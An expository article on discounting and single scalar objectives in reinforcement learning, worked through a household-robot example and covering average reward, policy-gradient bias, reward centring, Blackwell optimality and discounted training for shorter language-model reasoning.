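# Discounting over time and single scalar objectives in the design of AI agents

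## What are a discount factor and a scalar objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Each instalment of the score is a reward. To turn a stream of rewards into a goal, designers usually express everything they care about in a single number, which makes the objective scalar, and give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward's weight by a fixed number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor and written γ (gamma), for each further step of delay. Paul Samuelson had introduced the same scheme in economics in 1937 as a model of discounted utility.

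At each step, a household robot observes the state of the house, which in this simple example is either sound or worn, and takes one of two actions, cleaning or repairing. The house then enters its next state and the robot receives a reward. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe this setup in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

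*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the running example of a manager who either keeps or replaces a bus engine. Its numbers can also describe a robot that either cleans or repairs a house. Cleaning a sound house earns 1, and there is an even chance that the house is worn at the next step. Cleaning a worn house earns 0.2, and the house stays worn. Repairing the house earns −0.5 in either state and makes it sound again. A robot that considered only its next reward would never repair the house, because cleaning earns at least 0.2 and repairing earns −0.5.

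### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return is the sum of rewards, usually discounted, that the agent collects from some moment on. If r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the one after that, and so on, then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ = 0, only the immediate reward r₀ counts, so the agent is myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

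Chance plays a part in what happens to the house, so the robot cannot know its return in advance. The value function gives, for each state, the return to expect on average if the agent starts there and follows a given policy. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these values together: the value of a state equals the reward expected now plus γ times the value expected at the next step. For a robot that cleans when the house is sound and repairs when it is worn, the equation takes this form:

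V(sound) = 1 + γ × [½ V(sound) + ½ V(worn)]

V(worn) = −0.5 + γ × V(sound)

At γ = 0.9, the solution is 5.34 for a sound house and 4.31 for a worn one. Repair is the right choice in a worn house. If the robot instead cleaned once more and repaired a step later, its expected return would be 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, which is less than the 4.31 it expects from repairing now.

The best policy includes repair only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.61. Below that, the best policy is to keep cleaning a worn house forever for a reward of 0.2 per step, even though a robot that repairs would average 0.5 per step over the long run.

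Bellman's equation is useful in practice because it replaces one large choice among whole plans with many small choices among next steps. Rawat recounts Bellman's calculation that solving a ten-stage plan with ten options at each stage as a single problem takes ten billion evaluations, or nearly 2.8 million hours at one per second.

### How fast the weights fall

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward's weight falls to one half after about 69 steps, to 0.37 after 100 and to about 0.00004 after 1,000. A repair that would prevent 10,000 units of damage 1,000 steps from now is therefore worth about 0.43 today, less than one step of cleaning in a sound house.

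With γ = 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has the same return as a single immediate reward of 100. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. It is only a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter to the agent, since 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share of the total weight. If that share is 1 per cent, the horizon for γ = 0.99 is 459 steps.

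The discount factor doesn't determine how long a step lasts. A hundred steps take under two minutes for a robot that acts once a second, but more than three months for one that makes a single decision a day. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the related objection that this kind of discounting introduces an arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ), which the designer has to supply.

Because the weight shrinks by the same proportion at every step, the curve γ^t is exponential. Living creatures seem to follow a different one. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite a large body of experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, giving a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt) for some positive k, though they add that researchers have disputed the accuracy of this model. With k = 0.01 the two curves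 start out almost together and then part:

| Delay in steps | Exponential weight, γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.091 |

On the exponential curve, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's present value by 1 per cent. On the hyperbolic curve, the percentage reduction shrinks as the delay grows, and is about 0.09 per cent by step 1,000.

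An agent whose discount rate falls with delay can reverse its own plans. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the stranger offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 per day reproduces both choices. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth about $917,000 today, but from a year away the larger sum is worth about $14,800 and the smaller about $13,500. If the person applies the same curve afresh on day 365, they switch to the smaller sum. They lack time consistency, the property that a plan preferred today is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out, if nothing new has been learned. An exponential discounter doesn't switch, because a year's delay multiplies the value of both sums by the same factor. Fedus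 and colleagues credit Robert Strotz with proving in 1955 that, among curves that depend only on the delay from the present, only exponential ones are time-consistent.

### What the discount factor can stand for

The formula is always the same, but γ can represent a preference for earlier rewards, a chance that the process ends, or a device for making the mathematics tractable and the learning stable. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) treat the first two as facts about the problem and the third as part of the method for solving it.

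As a preference, γ records how much better it is to have a reward now than one step later. The quantity (1−γ)/γ then works like an interest rate, and for γ = 0.99 it comes to about 1.01 per cent per step. (Terms vary here. Sutton and Barto call γ itself the discount rate, a phrase that economists generally keep for the interest-like quantity.)

The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the process continues for another step. Suppose a robot adds up its rewards without discounting, but at every step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that its expected total reward equals the expected return of a robot that runs for ever with γ = 0.99, from any state and under any policy. This requires the risk to be the same whatever the robot does, which isn't true if the robot can fall down the stairs.

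It also requires the designer to know the risk. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou that covers the case where the risk is unknown. With a known hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving to time t follows the exponential curve e^(−λt). If the agent is unsure of λ, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging the survival curves over those beliefs gives the hyperbola 1/(1+kt). A high hazard usually ends an agent's run early, so an agent that is still running after 1,000 steps is probably somewhere safe. This partly defends hyperbolic discounters against the charge of irrationality, but it does not justify the change of mind on day 365. Someone who has waited a year and seen no harm has learned that the risk is low, and should now be willing to wait one more day. They would abandon the plan only if they ignored that evidence and restarted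 the curve from the beginning.

One use of γ as a mathematical device is to keep infinite sums finite. If the household robot runs for ever without discounting, a policy that earns 0.5 per step and one that earns 0.2 per step both have an infinite total, so totals cannot rank them. Any γ below 1 makes both returns finite, provided that the rewards are bounded. It also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve. Applying the equation once to any two guesses at the value function shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction, and repeating it leads to the one correct answer from any starting point. A smaller γ guarantees faster progress. After 100 rounds, the gap is at most 0.00003 of its original size at γ = 0.9, but the guarantee is only 0.37 at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher add that discounting reduces the noise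 in some of the estimates an agent learns from but introduces a systematic error. The hyperbolic curve is much less convenient, because its weights add up to infinity over an endless future and it does not break down into the same one-step equation.

A designer who uses γ only as a technical device may still make the agent prefer earlier rewards. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that receive one reward at the end of an episode if they have met their goal. Discounting does not change the ranking of policies if every episode has the same length, but it favours early success if an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. At γ = 0.99, a policy with a 50% chance of success at step 10 scores 0.45, while a policy with a 90% chance at step 100 scores 0.33. A designer who wants the more reliable policy can set γ to 1,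 which is safe here because every episode ends.

Economists try to estimate the discount factor, while engineers choose it. Rawat describes economics as an inference culture, which tries to understand how people choose, and reinforcement learning as a control culture, which tries to make a system act well. To an economist, the discount factor is a primitive of the studied person's preferences, which Tjalling Koopmans derived from axioms in 1960. It has a true value, which the economist may estimate badly. An engineer has no such person to study. The reward comes with the task, γ keeps the calculation stable, and if training goes poorly, the engineer tries another γ, just as they might adjust the learning step size. This is reasonable as far as the calculation goes, but γ also affects what the agent does. The household robot repairs its house at 0.9 and lets it decay at 0.6, whether or not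 anyone chose γ to express how much the future matters.

### Several objectives in one number

So far the robot has had one reward, but the householder cares about more than one thing. Suppose the robot receives a separate score at each step for cleanliness and for the condition of the house. Scalarisation turns scores on several objectives into one number, most often by a weighted sum. In the version that *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses, each weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1:

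r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

If cleanliness has a weight of 0.7 and condition has a weight of 0.3, a step that scores 0.8 on cleanliness and 0.1 on condition is worth 0.59, and a step that scores 0.2 and 0.9 is worth 0.41. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the order reverses, because the first step is worth 0.38 and the second 0.62. The weights work as an exchange rate between the two scores, and that rate depends on the units. Doubling all the scores for the condition of the house has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to cleanliness.

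Badly chosen weights can produce an agent that does nothing. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) describes an agent with separate penalties for each time step, for accelerating backward, and for accelerating forward. In the three settings where the time penalty had zero weight, the agent could end up always choosing the null action, which incurred neither acceleration penalty.

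Many designers combine several objectives into one number without writing down any weights. The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* receives a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels the reward from three cans. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that any problem with several rewards and fixed linear weights is equivalent to some problem with a single reward.

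Other ways of combining objectives can give different results depending on whether we combine the totals or the scores at each step. For example, a householder might judge the robot by the lower of its two totals, so that a high total for cleanliness can't make up for a low one for condition. If the robot earns 1 for cleanliness and 0 for condition at one step, then 0 and 1 at the next, the lower total is 1. But the lower score at each step is 0, and these add up to 0. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that non-linear preferences like this one break the additivity that many learning methods rely on.

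Where the weighted sum does apply, a score on objective i that arrives after t steps enters the return with the weight γ^t × wᵢ. The factor γ^t depends only on when the outcome arrives, and wᵢ depends only on its kind. Choosing γ raises the questions of whether later outcomes should count for less at all and what an agent does when they do. Choosing the weights raises the question of how to weigh different kinds of outcome against each other. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that one cumulative number can capture everything we mean by goals, and the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern give related grounds for ranking risky options by a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies that an agent with a scalar reward can only pursue one of its competing objectives or some scalarised mixture of them, and for goods with no common unit it is unclear what the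 exchange rate in such a mixture would measure.

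## Does discounting change what the agent is aiming at?

Discounting can change what an agent is trying to achieve, even when the designer uses γ only as a technical device and expects it to affect only how well the agent learns. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. An agent at a crossroads can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Both paths lead back to the crossroads, where the agent chooses again, and this repeats forever.

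Suppose that each loop takes five steps, with the left reward on the first step and the right reward on the fifth. The returns are then

Always left: 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

Always right: 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁹ + 2γ¹⁴ + … = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

The right loop has the higher return only when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which means that γ must be above about 0.84. Yet it earns 0.4 per step over the long run and the left loop earns 0.2, whatever γ is. At γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises its return goes left for ever and collects half of what it could have had. (The length of the loops matters. If the left loop took only two steps, it would earn 0.5 per step, and going left would be the better choice in the long run too.)

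Average reward is the undiscounted reward per step over the long run. It is often closer than the discounted return to what researchers want. Zhang and Ross (2021) point out in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that most of the successful algorithms train on a discounted objective, while the vast majority of benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated robots, score the finished agent without discounting.

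### Ranking policies state by state

The title of the 2019 paper makes a stronger claim than the crossroads example does. An optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and an objective function that gives each candidate one number. In a task that never ends, the usual definition of discounted optimality instead gives each policy a separate value for every state the agent might start from. It counts a policy as optimal only if no other policy has a higher value in any state. If one policy is better from some states and another is better from the rest, the definition ranks neither above the other, so it gives only a partial order of the policies.

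This does no harm when the agent can represent every possible policy, for instance in a table with a row for each state. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that at least one policy is then best from every state. For the household robot at γ = 0.9, that policy is to clean a sound house and repair a worn one.

Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table. Designers use a neural network or some other compact formula instead, a technique known as function approximation, and such a formula can't express every policy. The household robot shows what can go wrong. Suppose it loses the sensor that distinguishes a sound house from a worn one, so it can only choose how often to repair, with the same probability in both states. At γ = 0.9, three of its options compare as follows:

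| Chance of repairing at each step | Value from a sound house | Value from a worn house | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.60 | 2.37 | 0.257 |
| 15% | 3.54 | 2.44 | 0.272 |
| 18% | 3.46 | 2.42 | 0.274 |

The best policy repairs 9 per cent of the time when starting from a sound house and 15 per cent of the time when starting from a worn one. Between those two settings, any change that improves the value from one starting condition reduces it from the other, so the definition does not identify a best setting. Naik and colleagues argue that this is normal under function approximation, and that the "best representable policy" is therefore not well defined. Average reward gives each setting a single number, which is highest at 18 per cent.

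### Averaging over the states the agent visits

We could also get one number out of the discounted values by averaging them, with each state weighted by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run. The surprising result is that γ then drops out:

(1 − γ) × (average discounted value over the states visited) = average reward

To see why, suppose we start observing the agent at a random moment late in its life. At that step and every later one, the probability that it is in a given state equals the long-run fraction of time it spends there. The expected reward at each step is therefore the average reward. Discounting multiplies these equal amounts by 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the discounted total by the factor (1 − γ) gives the average reward.

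The robot that repairs 18 per cent of the time spends about 31 per cent of its steps in a sound house and 69 per cent in a worn one. At γ = 0.9, the values of these two states are 3.46 and 2.42. Their average, weighted by the time spent in each, is 2.74, and a tenth of that is 0.274. At γ = 0.5, the values fall to 1.12 and 0.30, the weighted average is 0.55, and half of that is again 0.274.

An algorithm that maximises discounted value does not necessarily maximise average reward, as the crossroads example shows. At γ = 0.8, the five states of the left loop have an average value of 1 and those of the right loop have an average value of 2, consistent with the formula. But from the crossroads itself, the value of always going left is 1.49, while the value of always going right is only 1.22. The right loop's average is high because of the states just before the reward, which the agent reaches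 only if it goes right.

Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, estimates the discounted return of each action in each state, assuming that the agent takes the highest-valued action from then on. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. At the crossroads, going right once and left ever after is worth 1.31, less than the 1.49 for going left, so the agent goes left. Q-learning doesn't account for how going right would change which states the agent spends its time in. For greedy methods like this one, γ is part of the goal, but it would only be a setting to tune for an algorithm that directly maximised the average over visited states.

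### What defenders of discounting can reply

A designer can remove the ambiguity by specifying where the agent starts. If every household robot begins work in a newly built house, the objective is the expected discounted return from a sound house, and the answer in the table is 9 per cent. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods and note that the resulting policy may not be optimal from other starting states. Naik and colleagues object that this objective gives undue importance to the beginning of the agent's life, since an agent that runs for ever may never return to its starting states.

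That is a good reason not to want this objective for a robot that will work for years, but it doesn't show that there is no objective. The title overstates the case somewhat. Its claim holds for the state-by-state definition, but once the designer has specified the starting states, the dispute is about whether the discounted return is the right thing to maximise. It clearly is sometimes, such as when γ stands for a real chance that someone switches the robot off.

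Many tasks end, so their rewards have a finite sum. Naik and colleagues accept this sum as a natural objective, although they regard tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only". Average reward can't distinguish between policies on tasks that end, because every step after the end earns nothing and every policy's long-run average is therefore zero. Dewanto and Gallagher treat the end of each episode as a step that leads back to the start. This makes the average informative, but it also favours faster policies. A policy that earns 10 points in 100 steps now ranks below one that earns 6 points in 20.

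An experiment with simulated robots shows how much this choice can matter. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained the same algorithms on two versions of several walking tasks. A fall ended the episode in the first version, while in the second it subtracted 10 points and returned the robot to the start, and later rewards still counted. They tested all the policies in the second version for 10,000 steps. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm, a humanoid robot trained on the never-ending version earned 8.0 points per step and fell about 164 times, while one trained on separate episodes earned 6.2 and fell once or twice.

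The agent could have earned the extra reward without the extra falls. In a follow-up on the never-ending version, the humanoid trained with SAC fell 215 times when the penalty for a fall was 1 point and about 2 times when it was 100. The reward per step, excluding the penalty, was almost the same (7.64 and 7.61). A designer who switches to a never-ending task therefore still has to decide how large the penalty for a fall should be, and the training results are sensitive to that choice.

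Another weakness of average reward is that it gives no weight to one-off gains or losses. If the household robot destroys 10,000 units' worth of furniture on its first day and then works perfectly for ever, its average reward is the same as if it had broken nothing. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that average reward ignores rewards earned in states that the agent passes through and never revisits. Finer criteria can break such ties, and a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, satisfies all of them.

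Average-reward methods also need assumptions about the environment that discounted methods don't. Most require the environment to be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, or to meet a slightly weaker condition that also allows some states the agent eventually leaves for good. A household robot's environment meets neither condition if the robot can fall down the stairs and never get up again. The robot's long-run average reward then depends on whether it has fallen, so there is no single average for the whole task. Wan and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in this situation, because the agent may get stuck while it is still learning.

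Without γ, the Bellman equation also stops being a contraction, so the simplest form of repeated updating may not settle at all.

### The factor that policy-gradient code leaves out

Q-learning derives its policy from value estimates. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, by changing the parameters of a neural network in the direction that raises the expected return. For the discounted return from the starting state, the correct direction is the expected sum, over all steps t, of

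γᵗ × (discounted value of the action taken at step t) × (direction that makes this action more likely)

Discounting appears twice in this expression. The action's value discounts the rewards that follow step t, and the outer factor γᵗ gives less weight to decisions later in the episode. Most code keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one. Dropping it helps in practice because, at γ = 0.99, the outer factor falls to 0.0066 by step 500, and an agent that used it would learn very little from the later part of a long episode.

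Philip Thomas drew attention to the missing factor in 2014 and left open whether the update without it follows the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that it need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two decisions in a row and receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses the first action both times. If it chooses that action with probability p₁ at the first decision and p₂ at the second, the chance of the reward is p₁p₂. At the first decision the reward is one step away, so the update for p₁ follows the slope of γp₁p₂. At the second decision the reward is immediate, so the update for p₂ follows the slope of p₁p₂. No single function has both slopes unless γ = 1. When the missing factor is restored, both updates follow the slope of γp₁p₂.

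Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which the shortened update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it must choose the first action with the same probability in every state. In the starting state, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −1. In the next state, the first action gives −2 and then 100, while the second gives 2 and then −100. Always choosing the first action is best whether one counts only the first reward or the whole sum, which is 99. With γ = 0, the shortened update uses only immediate rewards but weights both states equally, so the second action's advantage in the second state outweighs the first action's smaller advantage at the start. The update therefore pushes the agent towards always choosing the second action, for a total of −99. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and state that similar cases exist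 for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) explains that an update without the outer factor does not properly account for how changing the policy changes the states the agent visits. Q-learning at the crossroads has the same problem.

Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a widely used software library, and found that all eight omit the outer factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions this, and two contain false claims about the gradient. According to a revision of October 2026, the proof covers the plain update in tasks that end, but doesn't automatically extend to the complete versions of SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which change the update in other ways.

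These methods nevertheless work well in practice. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests treating the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. For tasks that never end, a formula in Dewanto and Gallagher's survey supports this reading by splitting the gradient of average reward into two parts. The first is the shortened update, taken over the states the agent visits in the long run. The second measures how changing the policy shifts the time spent in each state, and practitioners usually omit it because it is hard to estimate. The approximation is close when γ is near 1. On this account, a programmer who writes a discounted objective and then drops the outer factor may end up with an agent that roughly pursues average reward. For tasks that end, Nota and Thomas still describe the success of these methods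 as an open question.

### Reward centring

A designer who wants a high average reward can simply keep the discounted algorithm and bring γ close to 1, but the values then become very large while the differences between them stay small. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cycle of three states that gives a reward of 3 on one step, for an average reward of 1. At γ = 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst states is about 2 in both cases, but the part that all the states share grows from 5 to 100. Only the gaps help the agent choose an action, and a small error in estimating the shared part can hide them.

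The shared part is the average reward divided by (1 − γ). Reward centring removes it by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before the agent learns from it. The three values at γ = 0.99 then become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from all rewards lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change for any given γ. Centring therefore makes it easier to learn with a γ close to 1, but an agent with a low γ remains short-sighted.

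The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running average of past rewards. If the agent learns about one policy while following another, this gives the average for the wrong policy, so the 2024 paper instead adjusts the estimate using the same prediction error that the agent uses to correct its values. The main test was a queuing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. Ordinary Q-learning did worse as γ approached 1, but with centring, performance kept improving all the way to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings. At γ = 0.999, the learned values in frequently visited states were around 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it.

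The method isn't suitable for tasks that end. If an agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal, it has a reason to hurry. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

Wan and colleagues also tested centring on larger problems, using 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. Without centring, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 made most results worse. On a humanoid walking task, SAC's advantage over random behaviour fell by 68 per cent. Centring improved or maintained performance across the tasks and algorithms. SAC's average gain on the robot tasks was 158 per cent, but nearly all of it came from one swimming task, where the gain was 2,273 per cent. The average gain on the other 14 tasks was about 7 per cent. Large discount factors still reduced long-run performance with centring, though much less sharply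 than without it, so γ still needed tuning on these harder problems, which is less encouraging than the queuing result. Some applied work has nevertheless adopted centring. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), for example, uses it for groups of vehicles.

### Average-reward methods in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers drop γ and maximise average reward directly. As early as 1993, Anton Schwartz published R-learning, an average-reward relative of Q-learning. Zhang and Ross adapted trust region policy optimisation, a standard deep-learning algorithm, to average reward, and their version clearly outperformed the discounted original on the hardest simulated robots they tried. Their main theory assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows.

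In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) used average reward for goals written in a formal language, which can describe requirements on an agent's entire unending history. To check such a goal, the agent needs a small memory of what has happened so far. Adding this memory can create situations from which there is no way back, even if the original environment had none. Kazemi and colleagues designed the reward so that the agent can always get back, and reported better results than competing discounted methods in tasks without resets.

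The theory of average reward is improving, but discounting is still the default. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an October survey, lists average reward among the formulations "beyond discounted and episodic settings" and says it often needs substantially different techniques. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) describes how incomplete the guarantees have been, even for the basic task of estimating a fixed policy's values. The first proof that the standard average-reward method converges relied on an assumption that fails even when the agent stores its values in a table.

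There has also been progress on environments where the agent can't always return to an earlier state. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026), also from October, presents what it claims are the first average-reward algorithms that can handle such environments in general, essentially without a model of the environment and without converting the task into a discounted one. This would relax the assumption that the agent can always get back, which fails for a household robot at the top of the stairs. The robot still couldn't climb back up, even if the algorithm correctly valued the state at the bottom.

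## How close to one must the discount factor be?

The household robot repairs a worn house only if γ is above about 0.61. Above that threshold, its best policy stays the same however close γ comes to 1, which makes the policy Blackwell-optimal. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, so a designer who raises γ to improve long-run results needs to know how high it must be.

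The critical discount factor is the smallest number above which every policy that maximises the discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call it the Blackwell discount factor and prove that it is below 1 in every finite environment. The value of a policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either agree everywhere or cross a finite number of times. There are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is a last crossing, and after it the ranking never changes. In a worn house, for example, the value of repairing whenever the house is worn, minus the value of cleaning for ever, is

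(1.15γ − 0.7) / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ/2))

This is zero only at γ = 0.609, which is the robot's critical discount factor.

### Why the designer can't know the threshold in advance

The critical discount factor depends on facts about the environment that the agent is supposed to discover. It is 0.61 if a sound house has a 50 per cent chance of wearing out at each step, but falls to 0.49 if the chance is 10 per cent and rises to 0.80 if it is 90 per cent.

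The critical discount factor can be very close to 1 when two policies are almost equally good. If a repair cost 1.39 instead of 0.5, a robot that repairs would average 0.203 per step, one that only cleans would average 0.2, and the critical discount factor would be 0.997. A designer who chose γ = 0.99 would get the wrong policy but lose very little reward. Long delays also raise the critical discount factor, and in that case the loss can be large. If both loops at the crossroads took 500 steps instead of five, with the reward of 1 still on the first step and the reward of 2 on the last, the agent would need a γ above 0.9986 to go right. Below that, it would still miss half of the reward available.

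Raising γ a little at a time does not reliably improve the policy either. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an agent with three options, each leading to a fixed sequence of rewards. The first is worth 1 whatever γ is, the second 6γ − 8γ², and the third (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first option has the highest undiscounted total and is the only Blackwell-optimal one. It is best when γ is below 0.25, worse than the second option between 0.25 and 0.5, and best again above 0.5, except that the third option ties with it at exactly 0.75. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.75. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that, with enough states, the best choice between only two policies can switch back and forth any even number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A designer who tries several discount factors and sees the policy stop changing can't be sure that it won't change again.

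If the designer knows every reward and probability, and all of them are rational numbers, a formula in the same paper gives a value of γ that is certain to be high enough. For the household robot, the formula gives a value about 4 × 10⁻²³ below 1, although the true threshold is 0.609. A computer can solve the problem at such a value by linear programming, but the effective horizon is more than 10²² steps, which is too long for a learning agent to use.

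Some of this caution is unavoidable. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study two-player games with an element of chance, which include single-agent tasks as a special case. They cite earlier results in which the effective horizon must be on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states, or about a million for 60 states. They also note that no general bound exists without some limit on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary. In the robot's case, the threshold approaches 1 as the repair cost rises towards 1.4.

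An agent that learns from experience must also decide when it has learned enough. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, constructed an algorithm whose probability of choosing a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal shrinks towards zero as it gathers data. They also proved that such algorithms can stop after a finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour. In other environments, the agent may well have found a Blackwell-optimal policy, but it can't confirm this and stop.

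### Success first, brevity second

In tasks that end, a γ just below 1 can be useful because it makes an agent finish sooner without lowering its chance of success. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It starts with a small example in which an agent chooses among three policies and receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds.

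With numbers filled in, the quick policy finishes at the second step and succeeds with probability 0.9. The other two always succeed, but take three or four steps. One of them takes the fourth step half the time, the other 80 per cent of the time. Their discounted returns are

Quick: 0.9γ

Certain, 3.5 steps on average: 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³

Certain, 3.8 steps on average: 0.2γ² + 0.8γ³

The second policy beats the third for every γ between 0 and 1, because both always succeed and the second is faster. It beats the quick policy only when γ + γ² exceeds 1.8, which requires γ to be above about 0.932. At γ = 0.95 the three returns are 0.855, 0.880 and 0.866, so the agent chooses the faster of the two certain policies, as a designer would want. At γ = 0.9 they are 0.810, 0.770 and 0.745, so the agent chooses the quick policy and fails a tenth of the time to save a step or two. If the quick policy succeeded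 99 per cent of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.993.

The same ordering appears in any task with a single reward of 1 for success at the end. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful attempts, and ε = 1 − γ. Ayoub and colleagues show that the discounted return is

p × (1 − ε(L − 1)) + an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε²

where H is the maximum number of steps. When ε is small enough, a policy with a higher p wins whatever its length, and L decides only between policies with the same p. A policy that is Blackwell-optimal within a given set therefore has the highest probability of success in that set and, among those with the same probability, the shortest successful attempts. (Failed attempts earn nothing at any length, so discounting gives no direct reason to shorten them.)

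Keeping ε small is demanding for language models, which produce text in tokens (short pieces of words), with each token counted as a step. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the formula guarantees an error below 0.01 only if γ is above about 0.99993. Comparing discounted returns directly gives a looser but still strict requirement. If 100 more tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 90 to 95 per cent, they increase the discounted return only when γ^100 is above 0.947, or γ above 0.9995.

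Each question also has its own threshold. Ayoub and colleagues use the name "critical discount factor" only for the largest threshold in a finite collection of questions, because any γ above it is high enough for every question in the collection. The question with the largest threshold therefore determines how close to 1 γ must be.

### Shorter reasoning without lower accuracy

To test the idea, Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method has a model write several answers to the same question and then makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A program checks the final answer. If the model used K tokens of reasoning, the reward for an answer was

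γ^K × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + reward for correct formatting

They left the formatting reward undiscounted and excluded the final answer's tokens from K. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

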